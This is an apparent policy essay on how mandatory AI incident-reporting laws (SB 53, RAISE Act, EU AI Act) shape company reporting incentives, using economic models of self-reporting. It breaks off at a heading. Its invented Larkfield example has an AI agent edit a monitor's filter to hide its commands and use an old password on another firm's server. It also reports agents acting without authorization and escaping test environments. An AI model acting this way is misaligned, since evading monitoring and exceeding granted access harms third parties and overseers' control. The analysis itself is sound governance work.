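# How Mandatory Incident Reporting Changes Behavior: Underreporting, Defensive Reporting and Incentives for Candor

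## What incident-reporting duties require and where behavior can change

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal requirement that a company, institution or professional tell a public authority when something has gone wrong. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and employers have been subject to such rules for decades, and lawmakers have recently begun to extend them to developers of artificial intelligence. The authority needs the information because it cannot watch every place where accidents happen. But whoever holds the information is usually also the one a report can hurt, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. A duty to report can therefore change much of what happens before anyone files a report, including what a company looks for, what its staff write down and how its lawyers interpret the rules' definitions.

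An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, or any other event that a law makes reportable. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Safety researchers often count near misses as incidents, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) does, but legislators have mostly left them out of reporting duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's AI law with the European Union's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses in either.

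A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about an incident within a set time. A legislature creating one must decide who must report, which events count, who receives the report, how long the reporter has, and what happens to those who don't report. The test for whether an event counts is called the reporting threshold. Under a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, for example, public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they determine that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The company makes that determination itself and has no duty to disclose under the rule until it does.

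Incident-reporting duties fail in two ways. Underreporting means not reporting events that meet the threshold, whether deliberately or not. Defensive reporting means filing reports of little or no value to the authority in order to avoid a penalty for not reporting. One rule can produce both at once, so that the authority receives many reports of trivial events but does not learn of serious ones.

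### Learning and accountability

Governments want incident reports for learning, so that others can avoid the same failure, and for accountability, so that whoever caused the harm answers for it. They tend to pursue both aims together. For example, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability as aims of the same article of the AI Act.

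Wei and Heim looked at reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams, and concluded that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice. Learning requires many detailed reports from people who feel free to describe their own mistakes, while accountability requires named parties, usable evidence and penalties. Staff who would otherwise volunteer an account of a failure will hesitate if the agency reading it can fine their employer. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may have to build separate systems.

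The new state AI laws do not cleanly separate learning from enforcement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents California's law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, but the law also carries fines. The two purposes overlap more in Illinois, where the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to send its report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties. From 2028, those penalties will also cover a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. A report admitting that engineers skipped a review promised in the framework would then go to the office that can sue over it.

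### The AI duties in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois share almost the same threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, set the pattern. It applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it obliges them to report any "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

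- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output), and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack;
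- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has come to harm.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this definition and shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, so of the three laws only California's is in force today.

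Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Its start date, 2 August 2026, has passed, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is not in that chapter, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are, so on the most natural reading the reporting duty applies to almost no systems until the end of 2027.

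Article 55, by contrast, already applies. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The duty began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under it until August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

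The US government has demanded that AI developers disclose incidents, but no federal statute requires them to. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. In response, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and assigned a Pentagon official to design a process for it. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, could find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment.

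| Duty | Applies | Threshold | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice from December 2027 | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure (2024 text) | Left to member states (2024 text) |
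| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Serious incident, as above | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (2024 text) |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
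| Illinois General Assembly, AI Safety Measures Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| White House task force | Demand made in October 2026 | "Incidents" involving a developer's models | Immediately | None in statute |

The state penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that might pay them. All three legislatures reserve fines for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with exactly that revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under Article 55. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under these acts if they don't.

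### One incident, five decisions

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company large enough to be covered by every law in the table, leaves an AI agent running overnight on an internal task, making a slow piece of software build faster. A monitoring program keeps blocking some of the agent's commands. The agent edits the monitor's filter so that its later commands are not recorded. It then finds an old password and uses it to run work on a server owned by another firm, which handles appointment bookings for clinics. The server slows down, two clinics lose a day of appointments, and one patient who missed an appointment as a result is admitted to hospital a week later.

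Whether a regulator learns of this depends first on whether anyone looks. The agent made sure the monitor's record was clean, so somebody at Larkfield must compare that record with a separate set of machine logs to find the gap. This takes skilled hours and may turn up nothing. A reporting duty gives the company another reason not to look, because it may have to report whatever it finds to the state. Under SB 53, the 15 days run from discovery, so a report on an undiscovered event never becomes overdue. We should therefore expect the company to test and monitor less than it otherwise would. Detection can also be slow without any such motive. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and by Hoefer's account the company did not detect it until late September.

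Suppose an engineer does notice the mismatch. She can tell her manager, or she can cancel the old password, repair the filter and close the ticket as a logging fault. She might choose the quiet fix because she left that password unsecured herself, or because a release is due on Friday and her team would resent a delay. This can happen even if Larkfield's executives sincerely want to know. An outside reporting duty can make her choice harder if managers respond by treating every internal report as a legal problem for which someone must be blamed. If she keeps quiet, the company loses the internal record and the chance to learn from it.

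If word does reach the legal department, the lawyers have to decide whether the event is reportable, and the wording leaves room for interpretation. Nobody stole the weights, and the damage is nowhere near $1 billion. Whether loss of control caused bodily injury depends on whether the patient would have ended up in hospital anyway. The agent deceived its developer, but it is debatable whether the overnight run was a test designed to provoke deception and whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A careful lawyer could conclude in good faith that the event is not reportable. The distortion comes from lawyers reading the threshold too narrowly or, if they fear penalties more than the work of filing, so broadly that they report everything. Real cases have been no easier to classify, and Fischer and Presta judge that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met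 the states' threshold.

Under the voluntary federal guidance published in October, as Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator put in place, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. Larkfield's episode easily fits this definition, which is not backed by a penalty, but may fall outside the one that is.

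If the lawyers advise that the event probably qualifies, executives still have to choose whether to report it. The expected penalty for silence is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, which is the probability that the authority learns of the incident some other way. Reporting has a collateral cost, which includes nervous customers, a lower share price, and lawsuits from the clinics and perhaps the patient. A company that cares only about money will keep quiet when discovery is unlikely and the collateral cost is large, but will report anything that might conceivably count when reporting costs little and silence is risky.

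Finally, a developer must decide how much to say. California's reporting mechanism covers four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Larkfield could truthfully write that an agent accessed an outside system without authorization and that the company has since withdrawn the password, but leave out the edited filter, which is what other developers most need to hear about. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban is hard to apply to a report that is accurate but incomplete. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. Hoefer points out that a company might prefer brevity because a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a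 safety researcher. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, but that does not settle what a court may see.

Because the choices come in sequence, losses multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of reportable events get through each of the first four steps (someone finds the event, staff pass it up, lawyers call it reportable, the company files). The regulator then receives reports of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of them. If a heavier fine persuades the company to file everything its lawyers call reportable, the figure rises to 51%. But if the same fine also makes the company less willing to search its logs, so that it finds only 60% of events, the figure drops to 38%, below where it started. A regulator counting reports could not tell which step had changed, so a rise or fall in reports means little on its own, and a remedy aimed at one step needs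 to be checked for its effects on the others.

### Why most of the evidence comes from older industries

Nobody has yet measured how the AI reporting duties change behavior. California's first public tally of critical safety incidents, anonymized and aggregated, can appear from January 2027, and New York's from 2028. Illinois has until January 2029 to publish its first. Article 73 will produce little data before 2028. Almost all existing measurements come from medicine, aviation, banking, data protection and workplace safety, where the duties are older and researchers have had time to compare reports with independent records of what happened.

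It is hard to tell how far those findings apply to the state AI laws, partly because the laws cover only a handful of developers. A study of hospital reporting can compare hundreds of hospitals before and after a change in the law. With so few developers, a rise from two reports to four in a year could be chance, and readers may be able to work out who filed the reports in an anonymized tally.

A second difference is where AI incidents happen. A plane crash leaves wreckage, and a hospital death usually leaves relatives who ask questions, but when an agent misbehaves in a developer's own systems, the evidence is in logs that the developer controls. Outsiders do sometimes see this misbehavior. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its evaluation runs. It could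 record them because it was running the tests itself. Purely internal incidents are probably less likely to be discovered than incidents in aviation or medicine, which would make silence more tempting than the older data suggest.

Causes are also harder to establish. Wei and Heim describe AI incident investigation as still immature, and they expect the relevant information to be scattered among the developer, the businesses that build on its model, and the people who use the resulting products. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, have settled methods for tracing why a part broke. Larkfield's engineers might never find out why their agent edited the filter that night and not on the hundred nights before. Reporting thresholds based on whether a model "caused" an injury depend heavily on an answer that may not be available within 72 hours, or at all.

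These differences affect some of the five decisions more than others. An engineer's fear of blame is probably much like a nurse's or a pilot's, so evidence about what makes staff speak up should transfer fairly well. Older estimates of how many incidents go unreported, or of how large a fine must be to change a company's decision, are a much weaker guide because they depend on the chance of discovery and the size of the firm.

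## The economics of reporting yourself

Whether a company reports its own incident depends largely on what it expects to happen if it keeps quiet. Economists have modeled this choice since the early 1990s as part of a broader theory of law enforcement, which starts from the fact that catching offenders costs money. In 1968 Gary Becker pointed out that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more heavily. For example, *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) notes that a 25% chance of a $4,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $1,000 on average, but the second requires fewer inspectors. Offenders in Becker's theory decide only whether to offend, and *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds the option of confessing afterward.

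### The basic model

Each person in the model decides whether to commit an act that causes harm h to others. The act is worth b to the person who commits it, where b varies from person to person. The enforcement agency can't see who has committed the act, so it examines people at random, each with probability p, at a cost of c per examination. An examination always reveals the truth, so p is also the chance that someone who commits the act is caught. Anyone caught pays a sanction s. People are risk-neutral, so they treat a 20% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $200,000.

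With no option to confess, a person commits the act if b is at least ps, the expected sanction. Social welfare is the benefit to those who act, minus the harm they do, minus the cost of examinations:

W = ∫[from ps to ∞] (b − h) f(b) db − pc

Here f(b) describes how common each level of benefit is. The integral adds up benefit minus harm over everyone who acts. Kaplow and Shavell set the size of the population at one, so examining a share p of it costs pc.

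Now suppose the agency makes an offer: anyone who reports having acted pays a smaller sanction r and escapes examination. Someone who has acted loses r by reporting and expects to lose ps by staying silent, so that person reports if

r ≤ ps

If r is above ps, nobody reports and nothing changes. If r is at or below ps, everyone who acts reports it, and welfare becomes

W = ∫[from r to ∞] (b − h) f(b) db − pcF(r)

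F(r) is the share of people whose benefit from the act is less than r. These people don't commit the act, so they have nothing to report. The agency now needs to examine only people from this group.

The main result comes from setting r equal to ps. Both integrals then start at the same point, so the same people act and do the same harm. Someone considering the act now faces a certain loss of ps instead of an uncertain loss averaging ps, which makes no difference to a risk-neutral person. Deterrence is unchanged, but the agency saves [1 − F(ps)]pc because it no longer examines people who have confessed. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%. If the agency charges $99, or even $95, to those who come forward, offenders will report and deterrence will barely fall.

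Kaplow and Shavell show that much the same reasoning applies to accidents, where an act causes harm only some of the time and people report the harm when it occurs, as a factory might report a chemical spill. This case is closer to incident reporting, where a company has already decided how careful to be and must then decide whether to report the harm.

How much the agency saves depends on how many companies have incidents to report. Suppose that 100 of an industry's 1,000 companies have a reportable incident each year, and that the agency examines a random 20% of companies that haven't reported one, at $50,000 each. Without self-reporting, it examines 200 companies and spends $10 million. With self-reporting, the 100 companies report their incidents, and the agency examines 180 of the other 900 and spends $9 million. Since reportable AI incidents appear to be rare so far, a state would save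 little on inspections by getting developers to report them. It has better reasons to want the reports, such as early repair and lessons for other developers, but the basic model leaves these out.

The agency also has to keep examining those who report nothing. If it closed its inspection branch because reports were coming in steadily, p would fall to zero and people would no longer have a reason to report. Kaplow and Shavell show that some examination is always worth paying for once people can self-report. Without self-reporting, examinations may be so expensive that the agency does best to examine no one.

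### Why self-reporters should pay less

The model provides a practical reason to penalize people less if they report themselves, whether or not honesty deserves a reward. The penalty for a confessed offense should be a fraction p of the penalty for a concealed one, where p is the chance of discovery. If the agency discovers one offense in ten, the discount has to be 90%. Halving the fine for those who come forward will work only if the chance of discovery is at least 50%. Kaplow and Shavell thought that legislators often get this wrong by offering modest discounts even where the chance of punishment is well below 100%.

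People, including many managers, dislike risk, which strengthens the case for self-reporting. A cautious executive might prefer a certain $250,000 fine to a one-in-five chance of a $1 million fine, even though the gamble costs less on average. The agency could then charge self-reporters somewhat more than ps, and they would still report. Self-reporting also relieves the offender of the worry about being caught, a burden that benefits nobody else.

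The discount for confessing should shrink as evidence builds up. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish examination, where the agency doesn't know whether anything happened, from investigation, where it knows of the harm and is looking for whoever caused it. Someone who confesses on the first day of an investigation, when the chance of being caught is perhaps 10%, should pay 10% of the full penalty. If the same person waits until investigators have most of the evidence and the chance has risen to 80%, they should pay 80%. An AI developer could face either situation, since the state would not know that an agent had tampered with an internal monitor but may well know that somebody's software disrupted a clinic.

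Examiners' mistakes also affect the size of the discount. Suppose they fail to recognize 30% of the real incidents they examine, which seems plausible for AI because causes are so hard to trace. With a 20% chance of examination and a $1 million sanction, the expected penalty for silence is then $140,000 rather than $200,000, and the agency can fine those who confess no more than that. But errors also increase the advantage of self-reporting, because the agency needs more examinations to deter people when some of them fail, so each confession saves it more.

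### When reporting is itself expensive

Kaplow and Shavell's offender pays r for reporting and nothing else. A company also faces a collateral cost, written L. The simplest way to add it, as an illustration built on their model rather than a result of theirs, is to assume that L follows a report for certain and follows silence only if the incident comes out. The company then reports if

r + L ≤ p(s + L)

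Larkfield, the invented AI developer whose agent disabled a monitor and slowed a clinic booking server, faces a 20% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine for silence and a collateral cost of $0.5 million. The state charges nothing to a company that reports, so r is zero. Reporting costs Larkfield $0.5 million, while silence has an expected cost of 20% of $1.5 million, or $0.3 million. Larkfield therefore keeps quiet and expects to be $200,000 better off. Even with complete forgiveness, the state would have to pay Larkfield $200,000 to make reporting cost no more than silence.

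With r at zero, the condition becomes p ≥ L/(s + L), which here is one-third. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) derives the same threshold in a model of companies that must tell an authority about security breaches. The threshold rises quickly with collateral cost. The table gives the chance of discovery at which reporting becomes cheaper, for fines equal to New York's maximums for a first and a later violation.

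| Collateral cost | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 9% | 3% |
| $0.5 million | 33% | 14% |
| $1 million | 50% | 25% |
| $5 million | 83% | 63% |
| $21 million | 95% | 88% |

The last row is plausible. Laube and Böhme cite an estimate that companies lose an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach, or $21 million for a company worth $1 billion. But that estimate is for public announcements, and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so reporting an incident to the state may cost a developer far less.

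It therefore helps to separate the cost of reporting from the cost of being found out. If a confidential report costs Larkfield only $0.1 million while being found out still costs $0.5 million, silence has an expected cost of $0.3 million, so reporting is $0.2 million cheaper. Confidentiality works in this example because it lowers the cost of reporting but not the cost of being found out.

A government that wants Larkfield's report can change any of the three quantities. Holding the other two at their original values, it could:

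- raise the chance of discovery from 20% to one-third;
- raise the fine from $1 million to $2 million;
- cut the collateral cost from $0.5 million to $0.25 million.

Each of these leaves the company indifferent, and anything beyond it leads the company to report. But equal proportional increases in p and s have different effects. Doubling the fine raises the expected cost of silence from $0.3 million to $0.5 million, while doubling the chance of discovery raises it to $0.6 million. A company that is found out pays the collateral cost as well as the fine, so a higher chance of discovery raises the expected cost of both, while a higher fine doesn't affect the collateral cost.

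Franke and Simons (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Enforcement and disclosure*. In their model, companies must tell investors if their true value falls below a set level, and a company that conceals this risks a forced correction and a penalty. More intense detection increases compliance more than larger penalties do, because it makes both the correction and the penalty more likely. They also find that when enforcement leaves fewer low-value companies among those that stay silent, silence looks less suspicious, so some higher-value companies stop volunteering information that the law doesn't require.

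Raising the chance of discovery costs money, and it produces no reports until that chance reaches the threshold. Larkfield would still not report if the chance rose from 20% to 30%. Laube and Böhme therefore find that a regulator should audit either just enough to reach the threshold or not at all. In their model, a reporting duty backed by audits benefits society when breaches spread easily from one company to another, disclosure is cheap, companies are good at noticing breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. Otherwise, the duty can cost more than it saves.

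### When the law punishes only silence

American environmental law punishes failure to report a spill separately from the spill itself, and a company that does report may still have to pay for the spill. Kaplow and Shavell cite the federal statute on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can bring fines or imprisonment.

The state AI laws, by contrast, fine a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident but don't make having one an offense. In the model, r is therefore already zero unless the report reveals some other violation, as it could in Illinois from 2028 if an engineer had skipped a promised safety review. Legislators can't encourage reporting by reducing r further, because almost all of what discourages it is L.

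Collateral cost also provides most of the deterrent against the incident itself. Without a duty to report, an incident would cost Larkfield 20% of $0.5 million on average, or $100,000. Under a duty with a $1 million fine, the average cost is $300,000, even though Larkfield doesn't report. So the duty can make companies more careful even if it produces no reports, and a regulator who counted only reports would miss this effect.

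Protecting companies from the consequences of reporting can weaken their incentive to prevent incidents. If new protections cut Larkfield's collateral cost to $50,000, whether or not it reports, the company will report every incident it finds. But each incident will cost it only half of what it would have cost with no reporting duty, so Larkfield will have less reason to prevent the next one. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an agency could make up the difference by charging more for the confessed offense. The state AI laws don't give regulators a charge they can raise this way, so a legislature that heavily shields companies that report might need a separate penalty for the carelessness behind the incident.

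Collateral cost is also a poor substitute for a deliberately chosen penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the agency sets the penalty r slightly below the harm h to allow for the cost of enforcement. Nobody sets the collateral cost L, so it need not match the harm. An embarrassing but harmless failure can frighten off customers, while a dangerous one that few people understand may cost the company almost nothing.

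### Repair, concealment and partial confessions

Arun Malik published a model of self-reported pollution in 1993 that he had developed independently of Kaplow and Shavell. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, credit both with showing that an agency can reach a given level of compliance more cheaply when offenders report themselves. Later research mostly examines the other effects of self-reporting.

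One benefit of self-reporting is that companies repair the damage. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) compares companies that clean up only when they are caught with companies that report and so always clean up when it is worth doing. Repair may matter more for AI than the savings on inspections. If Larkfield stays silent, the clinics' software supplier may not learn that an old password opens its server, and another intruder could use it. Innes also notes that if everyone reports, a government can threaten silent offenders with very harsh penalties without ever having to impose them.

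Self-reporters also have no reason to hide. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, considers offenders who can spend money to lower their chance of being caught. That spending does nothing for society, and offenders who report themselves avoid it. But being able to hide also makes offenders less willing to report. Suppose the chance of discovery is 40%, so that silence would cost Larkfield $0.6 million and reporting $0.5 million. If the company can lower the chance to 10% by settling quietly with the clinics, silence costs $0.15 million plus the price of the settlement, and Larkfield will hide as long as that price is below $350,000. Whether p, the chance of discovery, is high enough therefore depends on its value after the company has done its best to lower it.

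Some incidents are much easier to discover than others. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) finds that the best policy is then to offer a reduced penalty that attracts only the offenders most likely to be caught, whom the ordinary fine would punish too heavily. This is sensible if the aim is to set penalties correctly, but less so if the aim is to learn about incidents. If the threshold were a one-third chance of discovery, Larkfield would report the agent that contacts the police but not the one that edits an internal log. The state would hear mainly about incidents it had a fair chance of discovering anyway.

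An offender can also confess to something less serious than what happened. Kaplow and Shavell cover this in a version of the model with many acts of differing harm. The agency there checks some of the reports it receives, and it checks reports of minor acts more often than reports of serious ones. Specifically, it examines someone who reports act i with probability

pᵢ = (r̄ − rᵢ)/(s̄ − rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the sanction for reporting that act, r̄ the sanction for reporting the worst act, and s̄ the largest sanction available. If these are $50,000, $200,000 and $1 million, the agency examines 20% of those who report nothing, about 16% of those who report the minor act, and none of those who confess to the worst. At these rates nobody gains by understating. An agency that files every report without checking any of them invites companies to send the mildest version of events they can defend.

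Processing reports also costs money, and with self-reporting the agency handles a case for every offender, not only for those it would have caught. If handling a case costs d, the net saving per offender is pc − (1 − p)d. With a 20% chance of examination (p) and a cost of $50,000 per examination (c), self-reporting saves $6,000 per offender when a case costs $5,000 to handle and loses $6,000 when it costs $20,000. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that reports of acts that do little harm may not be worth collecting. This supports a reporting threshold even if companies don't send trivial reports to protect themselves.

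Self-reporting does not necessarily reduce the number of offenses. An agency that adopts it will usually want to change its level of enforcement, and the companies it deters file no reports, so it has to keep examining them. Rablen and Samuel find that in a market with few competitors, where the agency chooses its policy to maximize welfare, compliance can go up or down. The direction depends on how concentrated the market is and whether large companies cost more to audit than small ones. Society is better off in either case, but self-reporting may not make companies as safe as a legislator expects.

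### When the assumptions fail

**The company knows that the incident happened.** Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that this isn't always true. A factory may not realize, for instance, that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list. Laube and Böhme assume in their model that companies miss 20% of breaches, because a study found that even the best detection software caught only about 80% of attacks. An auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it, so the company pays either way. With Larkfield's fine and collateral cost and a one-third chance of discovery, a company that reported everything it found would still lose $100,000 per incident on average because of the ones it missed.

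The risk of penalizing innocent parties by mistake makes severe penalties for silence less attractive than they look in the basic model, where no guilty party ever pays them. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with errors, everyone who pays the penalty for silence is innocent, because all the guilty have already confessed. Companies that fear such mistakes may report doubtful events to be safe.

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, find that companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. That finding is unlikely to hold in California, where the reporting period starts only when a company discovers a breach, so companies can delay reporting by spending less on detection.

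**The company may misjudge the chance of discovery.** Polinsky and Shavell point out that behavior depends on the perceived chance of discovery, not the actual one, and that people may take a year or more to notice a change in enforcement. AI developers have almost nothing to base an estimate on, because the duties are new and the states have no record of uncovering hidden incidents. If Larkfield's lawyers guess 10% when the true chance is 40%, the company will mistakenly stay silent. A state that hires more investigators will see no extra reports until developers learn of the hiring, which is a reason to publicize the first few cases.

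**The company acts as one person.** Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing the right penalty will usually pass suitable incentives on to its staff through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. But an employee can lose only a limited amount. Suppose a Larkfield engineer would certainly lose a $50,000 bonus by reporting an incident, but concealing it would carry a 20% chance of losing a job worth $200,000 more to her than the next one. Her expected loss from concealment is $40,000, so she keeps quiet, even if the company would have reported the incident. Larkfield could apply Kaplow and Shavell's rule internally and treat staff who admit mistakes more gently than those it catches. For serious misconduct, Polinsky and Shavell suggest personal criminal liability, because prison can deter people whose savings are too small for a fine to matter.

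**The company can pay.** In Kaplow and Shavell's model the largest possible sanction is the offender's entire wealth. For large AI developers the statute sets a far lower limit, $1 million for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers face no fine, so s is zero and the condition for reporting becomes L ≤ pL. That holds only if discovery is certain or reporting costs nothing, so any reports from these companies will have to come from motives the model leaves out, such as respect for the law or a wish to stay on good terms with regulators.

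Wealth does matter when the collateral cost is large enough to destroy the company. Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets has an incident that would bring $15 million in claims. If it reports the incident, it loses the whole $10 million. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of losing the same amount, for an average loss of $2 million. Raising the fine can't change this, because the company would have nothing left to pay it with.

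## Fear of lawsuits and prosecution

Lawsuits are one of the side effects of reporting that can lead a company to stay silent. A report can make a lawsuit easier to win even if a determined plaintiff could eventually have found everything in it, because it saves the plaintiff the search and establishes when the company knew of the incident. The threat of prosecution, which individuals face as well as the company, can encourage either reporting or silence.

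### How a report becomes evidence

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, reports to California on 14 March that its agent used an old password to enter the clinics' booking server. The report says Larkfield discovered this on 3 March. On 10 March, before anyone had canceled the password, an intruder used it to copy patient records. The clinics can use the report to argue that Larkfield knew of the danger for a week and didn't warn them. Without it, they would have to work out the discovery date from emails and repair tickets. Larkfield also admits in the report that the agent entered the server without permission. The clinics might otherwise struggle to prove this, because the best evidence is in Larkfield's logs.

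American plaintiffs get such documents through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. The clinics can still demand Larkfield's own copy despite California's exemption from public-records requests. But the exemption makes it harder for them to learn that a report exists, which matters because plaintiffs normally need some basis for a claim before they can demand anything.

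In a lawsuit, the documents behind an incident report are often more damaging than the report itself. California requires only a short, plain statement, but Larkfield has to find out what happened before it can write one. In the process, its engineers will produce timelines, theories and lists of what they should have done differently.

A report to one agency can also lead other agencies to ask for the same information. A lawyer interviewed for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) said that some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, often ask explicitly for anything a company has given to another part of government. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) describe how the Securities and Exchange Commission sought information from the law firm Covington & Burling, even though the firm was the victim of a cybercrime. They call this an abrupt departure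 from the government's traditional approach.

These routes lead to four kinds of legal exposure, which fall on different people.

| Exposure | Who brings the case | How Larkfield's report could help them | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | The clinics or the patient | Shows what the agent did and when the company knew | The company or its insurer |
| Regulatory | The agency that received the report, or another one | Points to breaches of other rules, such as a skipped safety review | The company |
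| Securities | Shareholders or the securities regulator, if Larkfield is a listed company | Shows that executives knew of a problem they hadn't disclosed to investors | The company and sometimes its executives |
| Criminal | Prosecutors | Supplies evidence of an offense, or of a lie if the report is false | Individuals as well as the company |

Reporting can also protect a company. Larkfield would be hard to accuse of a cover-up if it told the state within 15 days, and a prompt warning to the clinics might have prevented the second intrusion. Whether a report raises or lowers a company's total legal exposure therefore depends on what the company does after reporting.

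### Why companies put lawyers in charge

Legal privilege, which lets a company keep some documents out of court, has two main forms in the United States. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with outside experts whose help the lawyer needs to give it. Work-product protection covers material prepared because the company reasonably expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, and plaintiffs can often obtain the computer logs, but a company can hope to protect the expert's explanation of what the logs mean.

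This gives companies a reason to have a law firm hire the investigators after a cyberattack. The practice is common. Schwarcz and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

A ruling that year made the protection look much weaker. In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the data of 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day, and together they hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its final report, which explained which defenses had failed and what the bank should do about it, first to the lawyers. They shared it with the board, the legal department and some technical staff.

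When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach. The bank had failed to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit. The court also noted that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical and management employees. Sharing the report with people who could fix the problem therefore contributed to the bank's loss of protection from disclosure.

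The retailer Target had more success after its 2013 breach, when it ran two investigations. Its contracts with payment-card companies required the first, whose results it had to share, and its lawyers supervised the second. A court let Target withhold the second report. Few companies can copy this because they would have to pay for two investigations, and none of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed routinely used this approach.

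### What investigators don't write down

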